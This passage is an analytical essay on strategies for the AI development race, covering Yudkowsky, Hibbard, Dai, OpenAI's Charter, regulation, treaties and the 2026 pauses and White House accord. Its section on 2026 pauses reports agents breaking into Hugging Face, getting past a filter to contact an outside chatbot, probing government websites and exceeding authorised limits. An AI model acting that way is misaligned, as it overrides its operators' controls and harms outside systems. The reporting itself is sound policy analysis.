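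Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so he planned for the difficult local case, in which the first AI has to be Friendly. He thought that raising a hundred million dollars would be hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide. Political movements take decades, and history books mostly leave out the ones that failed. He didn't want a Manhattan Project for Friendly AI at that early stage, because he feared it would mostly add noise. He preferred multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had taken up the problem on their own.

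This argument compares the cost of each attempt, not its chance of success. A project funded with a hundred million dollars would have had to be both safe and first. If a small group had a 5% chance of finishing first and, independently, a 20% chance of getting the design right, its chance of doing both would have been 1%. A political campaign with a similarly poor chance of reaching its goal might still have slowed some projects if it fell short, whereas a Friendly AI that finished second might have been useless.

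Yudkowsky also applied the caution of his bridge argument to strategy. A group that prepares for a sharp jump can switch to a majoritarian plan if AI turns out to improve slowly, but a group that counts on slow improvement may get no second chance. This is a good argument for the technical work but a weaker one for racing, because a group trying to finish first has reasons to hurry and to hide its methods, and both make it harder to trust if cooperation later becomes the better plan.

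*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post on a forum that Yudkowsky's readers used, asked whether anyone was doing anything about careless rivals "besides just rushing to finish Friendly AI". The post suggested first building a more limited AI whose only goal would be to keep anything from seizing the world's computers until the institute was ready. But this AI would have to be strong enough to defeat every other AI, and its makers would have to know that it would not abuse that strength, so they would need to solve much of the Friendly AI problem first.

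### Hibbard's political objections

Eight months before Yudkowsky's draft, Hibbard (2005), the computer scientist whose smiling-faces proposal Yudkowsky criticised, attacked the institute's plan on political grounds. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* responded to a 2004 document in which Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that. He designed it this way partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who built the AI. In the terms of the race model, Yudkowsky was trying to lower enmity, since people would have less reason to mind who won if every careful project aimed at the same result.

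Hibbard read the document as advice to ignore politics and give money and time to the Singularity Institute, which would have to build AI before anyone else. He found it hard to imagine the institute winning against "very well-funded competition" from Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He also pointed out that if the AI could not work out a reliable collective wish, it would decline to create superintelligent minds, but nothing in the plan would then stop other people from creating them by other methods.

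If the institute got ahead, Hibbard expected the US government to take over its project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued the work or talked about it. He cited the precedent of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Officials ordered Davida to keep the device secret because it threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes. The case supports Hibbard only in part. Officials withdrew the order within months, after Davida and his university protested, and Hibbard himself noted that the government later more or less gave up suppressing such work. But a single AI system could be easier to suppress than encryption research, because a government could seize the system and the computers it ran on, while publications are hard to recall.

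*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* makes the same prediction about much larger projects. It predicts that the US military would eventually confiscate a leading project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", unless the military was already secretly ahead. It lists three exceptions: an unexpected take-off, a project that stays hidden, and a project that moves to a country where nobody can seize it. A small group that wanted to build the first Friendly AI would have needed one of these exceptions to apply.

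Yudkowsky's recorded reply to Hibbard was about smiling faces, and the strategy section of the 2006 draft comes closest to answering him on politics. It explains why Yudkowsky thought a political campaign would be too slow, but not how a small institute would beat Google or keep the army out. By 2013 the plan had changed enough to make these objections less important. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the institute was less concerned about "bad" actors building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with stable preferences. The institute therefore saw its main task as doing research and encouraging others to do it.

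Hibbard was right that the institute would not win the race, as it never built an AGI. He was partly right about who would get ahead. Google is a leading developer and Microsoft has financed OpenAI, but IBM, the Department of Defense and Japan's government are not at the frontier. No government had taken over a leading American laboratory by October 2026. Hibbard considered politics unavoidable, but his critique also implied that it would offer little help. He thought anyone who campaigned to prevent others from building AI would probably lose, because voters stood to gain so much from smarter machines.

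Some people influenced by Yudkowsky later decided that they had neglected politics. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that they invested too much in technical research and too little in "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build AGI, because they habitually deferred to him. Taken literally, this strategy requires everyone to agree, though persuading most people might be enough to pass laws that restrain the rest.

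### Secrecy and the problem of checking

A project can keep its discoveries secret to protect its lead or to keep dangerous tools away from careless people. Secrecy is a local strategy because only the project's own staff have to comply. It can fail if someone steals the discoveries or a single employee talks. Even if it succeeds, outsiders can't find the project's mistakes.

Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues against the institute's old plan, which he had opposed since 2004. He says people had good reasons to reject it even before they learned how hard the technical problem was. His main argument is that a small team working quickly and in secret cannot be trusted to have checked everything, however sincerely it tries. He compares its task with cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for their methods and invited everyone to look for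 flaws. Some of these methods still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof had relied on a wrong assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is much simpler and better understood than a self-improving mind, and the team would have had no public review.

A commenter replied that people do build very secure systems with enough care, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't prove that an expert can't know when a design is sound. An expert whose earlier designs have survived years of attack can know this, but nobody could have had such a record with superintelligent machines, because the first failure might have left no chance to try again.

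Another commenter doubted that a large public project would do better. The commenter argued that a democratic, bureaucratic laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, would have a fairer procedure but would still expose the whole world to a risk that most people had not accepted. If it waited for everyone's agreement, someone else would build the machine. This is a strong objection to assuming that a public project would be safe, but Dai's point about checking still holds, because a public project could at least let outsiders inspect its work.

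The debate also covered a newer version of the local strategy, in which the first safe AI does one limited thing to end the race. A common example is destroying all the graphics processors on which AI runs. Dai objected that the race would restart the next day, with everyone building new processors. The winner would therefore have to keep the power to stop other projects for as long as anyone wanted to start one.

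Dai had earlier suggested delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who might then solve the problem. Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence, but expected biology to be slow and regulators to forbid the experiments. A commenter on Dai's post objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so having more of them might only make both arrive sooner.

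### Merging projects, and OpenAI's promise

Merging two projects reduces the number of competitors, and in the 2013 race model, teams usually take more care when there are fewer of them. Two projects can merge without anyone else's consent, but merging all of them would need nearly everyone's consent, and whoever ran the combined project would hold enormous power.

A merger can also make the remaining competitors more afraid. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 removed one independent project, and DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the deal. But fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI the next year, which returned the number of independent projects to its earlier level and increased hostility. Companies also merge teams to work faster. When Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, it said the change would accelerate its progress.

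The leading laboratories came closest to merging in November 2023. Just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about combining the two companies, Reuters reported. Amodei declined, and OpenAI reinstated Altman within days.

OpenAI had made a similar promise in the *OpenAI Charter* of April 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes the idea behind OpenAI as "One Winning AGI Project" that is safe and clever enough to get things right, though the Charter accepted that another organization might run that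 project.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter would reduce the number of competitors when racing was most dangerous, and only OpenAI would have to keep it. But OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether it shared OpenAI's values and how close it was. A company in a close race can usually find a reason to decide that a rival fails one of these tests. If two rivals and OpenAI itself all had a good chance of success within two years, the Charter also would not specify which rival OpenAI should help, or whether it should help either.

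OpenAI's finances have made its promise to step aside harder to keep. In 2018 it was a non-profit, and stopping would mainly have disappointed its staff and donors. By 2026 it had investors who had paid for a share of its future profits. In September 2026 it was still training and releasing its own models, so it evidently did not think the time to step aside had come.

### Open development

In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released part of Novamente's code as OpenCog, a project that anyone could inspect, copy or join. The Singularity Institute was among its supporters, although the institute wanted a Friendly AI to come first. Open development does not require an agreement with rivals. It reduces the leading project's advantage because everyone has the same methods, and it lets more people look for mistakes.

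Goertzel and Joel Pitt defended open-source AGI development in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds, using OpenCog as an example. Wide scrutiny is more valuable if no design is certain to work, because people will need to notice and correct faults as they appear.

Because published work can also help a less scrupulous builder, OpenAI's founders planned to share less as AGI came closer. But nobody can recall code that others have already copied, so a project with such a plan has to recognise the last safe moment to publish. OpenCog never faced this problem because it didn't come near AGI.

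One compromise is to publish safety methods and keep capability methods secret. This works when the two are separate, but they often overlap. For example, training language models on people's judgements of their answers made them better behaved and also much more useful as products.

### Regulation

Regulation can slow every project in a country or set a minimum standard of care for all of them. With a minimum standard, each project has to trust the regulator to catch violations, but it doesn't have to trust its rivals' good intentions. Yudkowsky gave the hypothetical example of a law that makes researchers report their safety plans. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is a similar law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

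Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with the danger and listed regulation among the most promising for the medium term. They also pointed out that a proposal must ensure that most AGIs, or perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do serious harm.

A regulator might also be unable to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) warned that a system could behave well in tests while it was weak, but cause great harm once it became stronger. Tests required by law might therefore fail to identify dangerous systems.

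*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) reports another objection from opponents of early regulation, who expected countries to compete for the research and any country with strict rules to lose it. This objection was more convincing when a project consisted of a few programmers with ordinary computers. A company that trains its models in huge data centres can't quickly move the data centres abroad, although it can threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

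### Agreements between states

A treaty would deal with competition between countries directly. Shulman and Armstrong begin their case for one by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Other states can live with a new nuclear power because they can deter it or rely on an ally's weapons. But a state that merely develops an AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers every other state, either through an accident or by gaining overwhelming military power. States would therefore gain more from an agreement on AI than they did from nuclear agreements.

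An agreement to restrict AI would also be harder to make, because it would mean giving up possible gains in medicine, wealth and science to avoid a danger that may seem distant. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that a complete ban would need strong evidence of a high and immediate risk. An agreement to develop AI slowly, with better safety measures and shared benefits, seemed more realistic to them.

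Compliance would also have been hard to check. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have had to watch scientists and machines throughout each country. Checking has become easier since 2011, because training a leading model now takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A treaty could cover the factories that make the chips and the data centres that use them, but it would still miss improvements in method that let a project do more with its permitted computing power.

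Enforcement is harder still. States can punish a country for breaking a nuclear agreement after it has done so, but a state that completed a secret intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secretly breaking the treaty is worth 100 if it succeeds and costs 50 in sanctions if inspectors discover it in time. If they do so with probability *q*, cheating pays when

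100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* > 0

which means whenever *q* is below two thirds. Doubling the sanctions lowers the required chance of detection to one half. The calculation leaves out the danger of an accident, which makes cheating less attractive, and the fear that others are already cheating, which makes it more so.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help with enforcement. If such systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could impose safety rules on everyone and take the next steps slowly. This solves the enforcement problem by letting someone win the first part of the race, so it does not make that part safer.

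### The pauses and proposals of 2026

The leading companies took up some of these ideas in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

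OpenAI's next pause was wider. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

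These pauses show that a company in a close race can stop valuable work, at least for a while. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what rivals did. Rivals were also free to continue, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within a week of OpenAI's September pause. It is much easier for a company to stop briefly to repair its safeguards than to stop for a long time to let safety research catch up.

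A longer slowdown needs rivals to take part. Employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

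Outside evaluators would mainly change what rivals know about each other's progress. They could see systems that a company has not released, which matters because the possibility of a hidden lead is one reason rivals are unwilling to slow down. This would help only if the evaluators were free to tell someone outside the company what they found. They might also make matters worse if they confirmed that one laboratory was far ahead and the others hurried to catch up.

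Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to any action. A common pace would require much more, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a minimum testing time that every company observed. Competitors who agreed on such limits might break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. OpenAI was already asking for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, published the same month.

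### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model for safety and security reasons. The argument is that if companies already stop when they find a problem, they don't need a shared limit on how fast they proceed. This works for problems that a company can recognise in time and that hurt the company itself, but it is much weaker for dangers that the company's tests miss or that fall mostly on other people.

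Another objection is that careful companies and law-abiding countries would slow down most, leaving the lead to the careless. This is the strongest argument against pausing alone, but it is weaker against a rule that applies to everyone and that inspectors can enforce. It is also weaker if the leader's closest rivals are about equally careful, because letting one of them go first would then do little harm.

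Opponents also argue that a pause could make later progress more sudden. If researchers stop training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper, the first project to resume can take a big step at once. For example, if the price of computing power halves every two years, the same money would buy a training run twice as large after a two-year pause, instead of several smaller increases that people could have studied along the way. However, a long pause would reduce spending on chips, and safety research could continue in the meantime. Whether the pause helps depends on how much safety researchers can learn from existing models.

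Governments' main argument against slowing down is competition with other countries. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). *Against racing to AGI*, which the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote, responds that racing isn't in the interest even of powerful nations, because those who favour it underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. States that share this view would want to slow down out of self-interest, so a treaty between them would need less policing.

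### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

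The accord includes the main American developers, among them Meta, which had not supported a slowdown. An auditor could make it harder for a company to abandon its own safety rules unnoticed. But controls, auditors and committees govern how each company makes decisions, and a company can still decide to go faster. The accord also does not bind the Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

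Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. This falls short of the confiscation that Hibbard expected, but it brings the companies closer to the security services.

The United States and China took a first step on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that they would open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It might also lower enmity somewhat, if each side learns that the other takes the danger seriously. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build,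 and neither has agreed to the inspections that a limit would require. The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.
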